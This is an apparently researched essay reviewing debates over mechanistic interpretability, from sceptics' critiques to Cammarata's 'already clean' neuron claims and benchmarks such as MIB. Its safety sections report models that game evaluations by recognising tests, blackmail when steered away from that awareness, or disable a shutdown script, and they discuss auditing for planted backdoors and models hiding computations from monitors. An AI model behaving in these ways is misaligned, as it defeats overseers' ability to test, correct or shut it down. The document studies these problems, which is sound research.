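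They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out some of what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billion times smaller. If the explanation captured everything the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. It will tend to leave out the rare cases for which no simple rule works, and those are often the cases in which an AI system is dangerous.

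Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, calling the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". Besides saliency maps, the BERT illusion and SAEs, they cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, researchers found a group of components that seemed to be involved in one task, but these components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

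Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, takes the opposite view of complexity in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. It points out that biologists have learned a great deal about living things by studying them at several levels, even with imperfect measurements, whereas AI researchers can record every activation and repeat any experiment. Potts makes a similar comparison. But Jonas and Kording also had complete access to the microprocessor they studied, and their methods still failed to explain it.

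The compression argument is persuasive against the possibility of a complete explanation that a person could understand, but much weaker against the possibility of answering a narrow question. An auditor who wants to know whether a model recognised a conversation as a test needs only one fact about the model, which may take only a sentence to state.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also overstate one piece of evidence. They write that Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability by March 2025, but at that point the team had deprioritised research on SAEs, not mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Both authors prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using this approach look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to broad traits such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress those patterns. This also involves working with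 a model's internals, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is against explaining models from the smallest parts upwards, and it doesn't apply to much of the wider field.

Potts rejects most of the sceptics' claims, including the claim that interpretability has not improved AI. He says that in 2013 researchers used a new method for explaining an image classifier's outputs to build a better classifier, and that careful study of how models represent word order helped them handle much longer texts. Some of his examples count as interpretability only if the term covers any close analysis of a network. But he concedes that interpretability has "not really come close" to making AI safer, and that the gains so far seem to have come mostly from behavioural tests, changes to training and sound software design.

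### One imperfect check among several

Some of the field's leaders no longer expect interpretability to provide guarantees about AI systems. In his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

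The usual argument for relying on interpretability is that a capable model can tell its developers what they want to hear, but faking its internal computations would be much harder. This may be true, but the argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, which has serious faults of its own. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) miss features and reconstruct activations with errors. Researchers have no ground truth for measuring how much of a model they have understood. Besides some simple mechanisms, models seem to contain a long tail of special-case rules and partly learned heuristics that nobody has explained. A capable model might also learn to hide its computations from the tools that auditors use.

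The hardest task for interpretability may be proving that something is absent from a model. Failing to find a mechanism for deception would not show that the model is honest, though finding one would be informative. Nobody knows whether an auditor would have to understand 90% or 99.99% of a model to rule out deception.

These predictions about future research could be wrong, especially if AI systems take over much of the work. They also leave a role for interpretability alongside other safeguards, because even a fairly inaccurate method is worth having if it makes different mistakes from the others. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and a check on internals misses 30%. If the two fail independently, only 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of deceptive models get past both. But if the internal check catches only models that the behavioural tests also catch, 10% still get through.

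### The pragmatic programme

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own, and describes what the team does instead.

A project starts from a goal that would help with future AI systems, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Researchers can't study those systems yet, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model that stands in for the goal. For example, they could take a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test and try to suppress that difference. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, training a probe or adding a direction to the activations, and develop new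 methods only if these fail.

The team adopted this approach because of its experience with SAEs. For six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the researchers improved SAEs by reducing reconstruction error, but they now think this taught them little about whether SAEs could do what the team had hoped. Nobody knew how low the error had to be, or what a lower error would make possible. The researchers learned much more from practical tests, such as those showing that SAE probes mostly did not handle unfamiliar text better.

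Google DeepMind wants researchers to state their evidence in terms that don't depend on interpretability. Suppose a researcher thinks a model can detect when it is being tested. Finding an SAE feature that affects the model's output and activates on texts that seem to be about tests would be weak evidence. Better evidence would be that adding a direction derived from prompts about testing changes how often the model resorts to blackmail, because people can observe blackmail without trusting a feature's label.

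A proxy task can also mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every lie the model doesn't announce. Google DeepMind therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed on the task but fail at the real goal.

The main objection is that great discoveries rarely come from planning for impact. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Google DeepMind accepts that the objection might be right and wants some researchers to follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It recommends time limits on exploration and aims for signs of progress within two weeks.

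Its favourite example of success did not follow this method. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic began by wondering what would happen if they made a model think it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often. Lindsey thinks measurable tasks are useful for checking a finding at the end, but not particularly helpful before then.

### The case for full understanding

In a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal that Google DeepMind gave up, which is to fully understand a network's mechanisms. He compares the simpler methods to debugging a program by making it print messages, which each provide a little information but can together suggest a false picture. A proper debugger shows the programmer at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks a full understanding would similarly help when two explanations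 predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming.

He also expects advanced AI to differ greatly from current models. Developers have a better chance of predicting when a safety method will stop working if they know why it works, not just that it seems to, and without that knowledge they may get no warning.

Gao disagrees that the ambitious goal lacks a measure of progress, because researchers could replace a feature's activations with those that its explanation predicts and check whether the model still performs as well. They could also test circuits with causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's swapping test. But he acknowledges that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers use weaker tests and try to make them gradually stricter. A sceptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023) had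 doubted the whole approach for much the same reason, that existing explanations account for little of a model's performance.

His evidence of progress is a comparison with the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 1,664 channels (26 attention heads with 64 channels each). Gao's team has explained tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their test was also slightly stricter, because they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over all kinds of training text, not just over prompts for the same task.

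As Gao points out, the comparison is seriously limited because his team trained new models to have simple circuits, whereas Wang and colleagues explained an existing model. His team's method can't scale to the most advanced models, and most neurons in the new models are harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. Gao's nearer goal is a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, released in 2018, which might teach researchers how to build a larger one.

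One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable because AI models absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. The reader added that even fully answering one question about a model would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could invalidate the answer. The reader saw little difference between settling for good but incomplete arguments and the pragmatic programme. Another reader defended Gao on different grounds, arguing that if developers use a detector to decide how to change a model, the model may end up evading the detector, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

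The two programmes disagree more about how to judge projects than about which ones deserve support. Google DeepMind wants to judge even ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, while Gao would accept a more faithful explanation of a small model as progress in itself. Others in the debate apply further standards.

| | What would count as success | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A scan that reliably detects most problems in an advanced model | A goal for 2027 |
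| Goodfire | Tools that trace a fault to its cause inside a model and repair it | Developers mostly retrain with different data |
| Potts | A real safety problem that interpretability helped to find or fix | No convincing case by August |
| Google DeepMind | Progress on a practical task that stands in for a future danger | Several partial successes |
| Gao | Explanations that can replace parts of a network without loss of performance | Zero on the strictest tests |
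| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Direct control of broad traits, such as honesty | Gains reported for their own method |

### What interpretability added in practice

Potts and Goodfire draw opposite conclusions from the same incident. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering and led it to encourage impulsive decisions. Potts points out that people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, worked out the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a feature at any stage.

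Goodfire replies that some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was off, and that good tools for examining the model might have helped them turn this impression into a specific diagnosis. That is plausible, but those tools did not exist. OpenAI also released the update despite a warning, so a lack of evidence was only part of the problem.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release later in 2025 is a better case for interpretability. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

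Lindsey's team tried to make the model less aware that it was being tested. They derived a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, much like a difference in means, and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this simple method.

Behavioural tests alone would have found part of the problem. The model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested, so anyone reading its answers would have had reason to distrust the 0% result. But readers could not have learned from those answers how the model would behave without that suspicion. Auditors could try to write more realistic tests, but this is difficult, partly because the model can recognise text written by another language model. Google DeepMind could not think of a method it expected to work better than steering.

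The 8% figure does not measure how the model behaves in real use. Steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. The vector might also have encouraged bad behaviour directly. Google DeepMind thinks this unlikely but says auditors must check for it. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the result depended on the choice of vector. If researchers kept trying vectors until one produced misbehaviour, the rate would partly reflect their search. Google DeepMind warns against this and says researchers should choose vectors by how well they suppress awareness of being tested.

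Google DeepMind does not count this as interpretability in the strict sense, because the researchers controlled the model while understanding little of what happened inside it. The audit is therefore the kind of case Potts asked for, in which studying internals helped with safety, but it also fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that developers can make models safer without knowing their mechanisms. It is weak evidence that researchers can read a model's hidden aims.

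Anthropic has tested that claim more directly by planting a flaw in a model and asking several teams to find it. Amodei reports that more than one team succeeded and that some made good use of interpretability tools. However, Google DeepMind says that in one such exercise the teams had access to the training data, a small part of which was obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

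Interpretability teams have also contributed to safety work without looking inside a model. Google DeepMind's team read transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro and found some signs that the model suspected it was being tested, along with expressions of frustration such as "My trust in reality is fading". The company briefly discusses this work in its safety report on the model.

In another investigation, the team asked why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that asking for the next one would cause it to shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, though its behaviour had looked like a drive for self-preservation. When they changed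 the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied every time.

The researchers had expected to need more elaborate methods if these failed, but they never had to examine the model's activations. The result matches Ségerie's expectation that prompting and readable reasoning would accomplish much of what was needed. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same fix. Google DeepMind suspects that models specialised for programming treat the shutdown script as a puzzle to solve, but it cannot check this because it has no access to the internals of a competitor's models.

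## How findings are overstated in percentages, names and headlines

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that neural networks are much easier to understand than interpretability researchers had thought. Cammarata co-wrote the study of curve detectors and now works at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the answer. He called the essay a working hypothesis. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history, while several experienced researchers said it changed little. Much of the excitement was about two percentages, 1.7% and 90%, which measure different things.

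### The case against superposition

If superposition explains why unrelated features share neurons, the grouping is arbitrary, and researchers have to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder or a similar method before they can study the network. Cammarata helped persuade the field of this and now thinks he misread the evidence.

His alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and extends to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think they were unrelated.

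The best-known example of a polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1, which responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he saw this in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. Pool-table corners and the pointed fronts of bullet trains also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it fires for foxes' faces but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

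People can find a common theme in almost any set of images that most strongly activate a neuron, so the examples that don't activate it are important. "V shape" is a better hypothesis than "cats and cars" because it predicts that some other objects will activate the neuron and that some animal faces won't.

Cammarata also reconsiders a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They had concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

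His strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data the same but added later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. He now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated features to share them, the smallest networks should have had the most arbitrary mixtures.

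This evidence comes from an image classifier, and "easy to interpret" is Cammarata's own judgement. It also covers only neurons, and superposition might also occur elsewhere. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that people often confuse the two ideas. Superposition means that a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. Polysemantic neurons are one consequence, but a neuron can also be polysemantic for other reasons.

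Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks something like superposition occurs in the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output, but not in MLP neurons. She argues that there is more need to compress information in the residual stream, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons while superposition remains a problem elsewhere in the same model.

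### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay contrasts a 2023 OpenAI project, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, with Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" in a modern language model have one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the essay, warned that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement.

The 1.7% comes from the project in which GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. It is the share of neurons, 5,203 in total, for which GPT-4's short label explained more than half of the variation in activation. Each label's score was a correlation, whose square gives the share of variation explained, so a neuron counted only if its label scored above about 0.71. A neuron whose label scored 0.6 would not be counted, although the label would explain 36% of the variation. A neuron with a single clear meaning would also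 not be counted if GPT-4 didn't identify that meaning or couldn't predict the activations from it.

Hindustan Times reports a newer figure for the same model, GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, Cammarata estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons have just one main meaning. The network had not changed since 2023, so none of the rise from 1.7% to 70% can come from modern models having cleaner neurons. Some of it comes from better tools and some from asking an easier question, but it is impossible to tell from the two percentages how much each contributed. The sample is large enough that chance would move the 70% figure by only about four points either way.

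The 90% is for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In what Cammarata calls preliminary audits, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A pole is one direction of a neuron's response. Neurons in Qwen can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and the audit counts these separately. (Activations in GPT-2 XL hardly go below zero, so the issue barely arises there.)

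Counting poles rather than neurons can make a model look simpler. Suppose 100 neurons each have a positive and a negative pole, and 180 of the 200 poles have one job each. The other 20 poles could belong to anywhere from 10 to 20 neurons, so only 80 to 90 neurons have a single job at each pole. One of these neurons could still respond to cats in the positive direction and tax law in the negative direction. It would count as two clean poles, although most people would call it a neuron with two unrelated meanings.

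The essay gives other high figures too, and each counts something different.

| Figure | Network | What researchers counted | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's label explains over half the variation |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
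| About 97% | Small sets that Cammarata examined more closely | Strong activations | Not an arbitrary mixture |
| 99–100% | Improved InceptionV1 | Neurons in the last layer | Easily interpretable |

The results also depend on how weak an activation researchers are willing to count. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and a Titanic neuron that responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Counting weak activations lengthens the list of things a neuron responds to, though he finds that these are usually related. Huang and colleagues used a much stricter test in their audit of the 2023 labels, counting any activation above zero.

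A poor tool can also make a neuron seem less coherent than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because Cammarata's tool used only the text before each activation. The neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

The hardest choice is what to count as one job for a neuron. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata recommends counting a neuron as a single unit even if it has two or three meanings, because the network has grouped them by similarity. More abstract descriptions can cover more of these meanings, but they may be harder to test. One of his examples is a neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase turns out better than the expensive alternative. That description may be accurate, but a reader can't tell from it alone whether it predicts the neuron's activity or is just broad enough to cover the examples it was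 based on.

Another of his cases is more convincing because he could check the connection independently. A neuron in a frontier language model mostly fired on "pr", but also on strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr".

A fair comparison with 2023 would mean testing the new descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons the way OpenAI tested the old labels, by how much of the variation in activation they predict. The result could be far above 1.7% and still well below 70%.

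### What the critics disputed

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that understanding each neuron separately would be enough. In an example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

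*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises further objections that MIT Technology Review gathered on 19 October. Christopher Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings are understood, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Leo Gao's view is less well documented, but Mowshowitz quotes an observer who wrote that interpretability researchers, including Gao, were calling the essay "fine" while others celebrated it.

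Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% do not contradict each other, because knowing what each neuron responds to is much less than knowing how the neurons work together. Suppose a calculation uses ten neurons, and each has a 90% chance of having one main job. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten have one main job is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). Even then, a researcher would have to explain how the ten produce the result. But *Media Monitor* reports Hilton's figure without defining what he is counting, so the figure is better read as a strong expression of doubt than as a measurement.

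Cammarata expects explaining neurons to get easier over time, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, just as each answer in a crossword limits the answers that cross it. Nanda and Potts are not convinced that progress on single neurons will help explain whole models. The percentages can't settle this disagreement, because they all measure parts of a network one at a time.

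The essay itself contains many of the necessary warnings. Cammarata writes that the exact percentage depends on the choice of thresholds and that readers should treat it as a broad guide. He says he once removed the overall score, but early reviewers felt they had no reference point without a rough number. He also suggests that studying neurons and their connections might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels this highly speculative. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

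On 30 October he revised the essay to make clear that neuron 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share. This is a more modest claim than calling it "a V-shape neuron". The original description of what activated the neuron was correct. If Cammarata is right, the mistake was to call cats and cars unrelated.

But the essay makes some claims without these warnings. Its subtitle says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The text supports this with preliminary audits and leaves details for the largest models to a companion paper. Someone who reads only the title and subtitle will come away with a stronger claim than someone who also reads the footnotes.

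### Tests published after the essay

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which appeared on 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons in language models are sparse, that short descriptions fit them, and that their activity is predictable. They tested machine-written descriptions by using them to predict when neurons fire, which is closer to OpenAI's 2023 test than a judgement about "one main job" is. They also compared neurons with random directions, the control that had exposed the BERT illusion. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors, all at Goodfire, so the paper isn't an independent replication.

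testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work but pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether its methods apply to models with unpublished architectures.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, independently tested the claim about sparsity. Tigges and colleagues had measured it on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons, called experts. For every token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and set the others to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

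The 7.8% figure excludes the shared expert, which processes every token and which inneratom-ai had left untouched. When they included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. When they ranked all the active neurons together, they needed 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. All three percentages correctly describe the same model's sparsity, but readers can compare them with other models only if they know which neurons were counted.

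A share can fall even as the absolute number rises. inneratom-ai measured 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models are therefore sparser by share, but researchers have more neurons to explain for each token. If Cammarata's 90% applied to the neurons of the largest Gemma model, about 28,600 of those 286,000 would still lack a single main function.

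They also found that splitting a model into experts can make its neurons look more selective than they are. In two models, much of this apparent selectivity came from how the models sort tokens among experts before the tokens reach the neurons. They had not yet repeated this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the result might differ.

The title *LLMs are not already clean* claims more than the study measured. A model could use hundreds of thousands of neurons for each token, and each neuron could still have one clear job. At the end of November, inneratom-ai was still preparing a separate label-based test of the 90% claim.

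In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found more support for Cammarata by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They describe a neuron in a Llama model that raises the score of "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if a researcher counts the topics that activate it, but only one if the researcher counts what it adds to the output.

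Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for research on single neurons, but it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. A neuron that never contributes two unrelated concepts at once could still contribute them in different texts.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) compared neurons with other tools on practical tasks. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Selected neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. These comparisons help show what single neurons are useful for, which an overall percentage of interpretable neurons does not measure.

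*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also supports this. It finds that many features of transcoders, which are networks that learn to imitate part of a model, closely match single neurons. For the features that matched, the neuron's activation predicted whether the feature was active with a median AUROC of at least 0.977. Some researchers who looked beyond neurons for better units may therefore have found the neurons again. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, still says that researchers turned to other units because individual neurons are often polysemantic.

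### A percentage of what?

A percentage can also mislead when everyone agrees on the measurement but the starting point is too easy. To find out how much of a language model's ability a sparse autoencoder (SAE) preserves, researchers can replace the model's activations with the SAE's approximation of them. A common score is

loss recovered = (loss after ablation − loss with the SAE) / (loss after ablation − original loss)

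Suppose the model's original loss is 3.0 and the SAE raises it to 3.4. If replacing the activations with zeros raises it to 11.0, the SAE recovers 7.6/8, or 95%. If a gentler ablation raises the loss only to 5.0, the same SAE recovers 1.6/2, or 80%. The SAE does the same damage in both cases, but the first score looks much better because zeros damage the model far more than the gentler ablation does.

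Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that people outside the field did not realise how much SAEs damaged a model's performance. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He based this on published trends relating a model's loss to the computing power used to train it.

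Changes in loss are easy to misread because reducing loss by the same amount takes more training as a model improves. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 therefore undoes much more training than an increase from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq partly blamed this misunderstanding on papers that report loss on a linear scale.

Gao replied that he basically agreed, and that measuring loss recovered against zeros gives "misleadingly big numbers". Nanda thought that converting losses into computing power was sensible in principle but usually difficult, because researchers rarely have the right trend for a given model. He preferred to report the change in loss itself. Similarly, the 2.9% rise in Goodfire's test is small, but it doesn't mean that the model kept 97.1% of its abilities.

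### Names and headlines

A feature's name can exaggerate a finding. Early work with sparse autoencoders found a feature for "God" in a very small language model. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that when people looked more closely at such features, one thought to mean "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. The name described the clearest examples, but readers could easily assume it described everything that activated the feature.

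News coverage tends to make such names sound even more powerful. After Anthropic found features in Claude and changed some of them, New Atlas ran the headline *World-first research dissects an AI's mind, and starts editing its thoughts*. It wrote in one caption that a feature concerned the model's "understanding of how to develop biological weapons", and in another that editing the strengths of the AI's connections could radically alter its behaviour. In the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, however, the researchers turned up a feature's activation while the model was running, rather than editing connection strengths.

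Headlines about Cammarata's essay left out caveats that appeared in the articles. MIT Technology Review's headline called it an "explosive claim that's upended the AI world", though the article reported doubts from Potts, Hilton and Nanda. The headline of Xataka's Spanish article *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* says that a scientist believes he is about to solve the problem of understanding AI, but the article says that Cammarata offers an ambitious research hypothesis and no definitive proof.

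Some enthusiasts were more careful in long pieces than in short posts. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote in a post that the day the essay was published might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. His longer piece, *The Beauty of Something Grown*, warns that Cammarata may well be wrong, or may be right about the discovery but wrong about what it means.

Overstatement had reached lawmakers by 2023, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, gave written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. Supporters of AI safety rules often pointed out that these models are "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can properly inspect. The firm replied that recent advances had "resolved" this issue, and used the claim to defend open-source models.

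Nothing interpretability researchers had published supported this. The best-known results that year were OpenAI's neuron labels, most of which were poor, and Anthropic's study of a one-layer transformer. Releasing a model openly lets anyone look at its weights, but those weights are the numbers researchers are still trying to explain. Even Amodei, one of the field's strongest supporters, described understanding AI models as an urgent unsolved problem in 2025.

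## Benchmarks with known answers

Jonas and Kording could tell that the Donkey Kong transistor was a mistake because they knew how the chip worked. The reform that interpretability researchers propose most often is to test their own methods in a similar way. A benchmark fixes the task, the data and the scoring in advance, so researchers can't pick a test that suits their method. Some benchmarks use networks whose workings researchers already know. Others, such as AxBench and Google DeepMind's proxy tasks, measure how useful a method is. Benchmarks with more certain answers tend to rely on networks that are less like the ones people use.

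### Networks that follow a known program

Tracr, a tool that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, provides the most certain answers. Given a short program, it calculates the weights of a transformer that carries the program out. Because the transformer isn't trained, the researcher knows what every attention head does and can count how many of the relevant connections a circuit-finding method identifies. Miller and colleagues' letter-counting transformer was built this way.

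Compiled networks are tidier than trained ones. By default, Tracr gives each variable in the program its own part of the activations and leaves most weights at zero, so a method can succeed without having to separate features that share neurons.

InterpBench (2024) also uses networks whose circuits are known, but it trains them to match a program. Training copies activations from one run to another and penalises the network if its answer differs from the program's after the same change, or if components outside the intended circuit affect the answer. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary model.

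Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that the tasks are still fairly simple because people have to design the circuits by hand. The second penalty also creates a cleaner boundary between the circuit and the rest of the model than a natural network has. When Wang and colleagues removed the Name Mover Heads from GPT-2 small, heads that normally did little took over. A method that does well on InterpBench may never have been tested on such a case.

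### Planted flaws

Casper had asked for tests of whether interpretability helps people find something they need to know. In 2023 he and his colleagues planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. The triggers included small patches pasted onto the image, textures applied to the whole image, and ordinary objects such as a fork.

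They first tested 16 methods that highlight the important parts of an image. These methods often failed to highlight the trigger, even in images that contained it. They then tested methods that generate images to show what a network responds to, and asked people to identify the trigger from those images.

Asking people to identify a planted trojan's trigger is a fairer test of usefulness than a researcher's opinion of a striking picture, but it is easier than real auditing. Participants knew that there was a trigger and chose it from a list. Flaws that arise in ordinary training may also lack both the single, sharp rule and the short description that a planted trojan has.

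### One method through the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) covers four tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It uses GPT-2 small, three larger models with up to eight billion parameters, and one network trained using the InterpBench method to contain a known name-completion circuit. Researchers can develop a method on public data, but MIB also scores it on a private test set. For name completion, the private set contains names that don't appear in the public data.

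One MIB track tests methods for finding circuits. Each method scores the network's connections by importance, and MIB uses the highest-scoring ones to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. It then measures each circuit's faithfulness with the formula that compares the circuit with the full model and a fully ablated one.

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used faithfulness for two different purposes. Some wanted the parts that help a model do a task, while others wanted every part that affects the answer, including those that make it worse. MIB therefore has two scores:

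performance ratio = area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size

model distance = area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1

Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 when empty, 0.8 with 10% of the connections, and 1 with 50% or more. Joining these points with straight lines gives the method a performance ratio of 0.90 and a distance of 0.10. Another method's circuits reach 1.4 at both 10% and 50%, because they leave out the parts that work against the right answer. Its performance ratio is higher, at 1.23, but its distance is worse, at 0.30. The second method is better at finding what helps the model, while the first describes what the model does more accurately.

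How a method is judged can depend heavily on the test, as exact patching shows. Exact patching patches each connection separately, using two contrasting prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) only estimates the effects, so one would expect exact patching to do better. A refinement of EAP, called EAP-IG, repeats the estimate at several points between the two prompts.

The table's first column gives the AUROC for distinguishing the known circuit's connections from the rest, where higher is better. The other columns give the distance from the full model, where lower is better.

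| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Exact patching got the best score on GPT-2, the model that researchers had studied most. On Qwen, it scored far below its own approximation. On the network with the known circuit, it did worse than a random ranking, tending to rank the real connections below the irrelevant ones.

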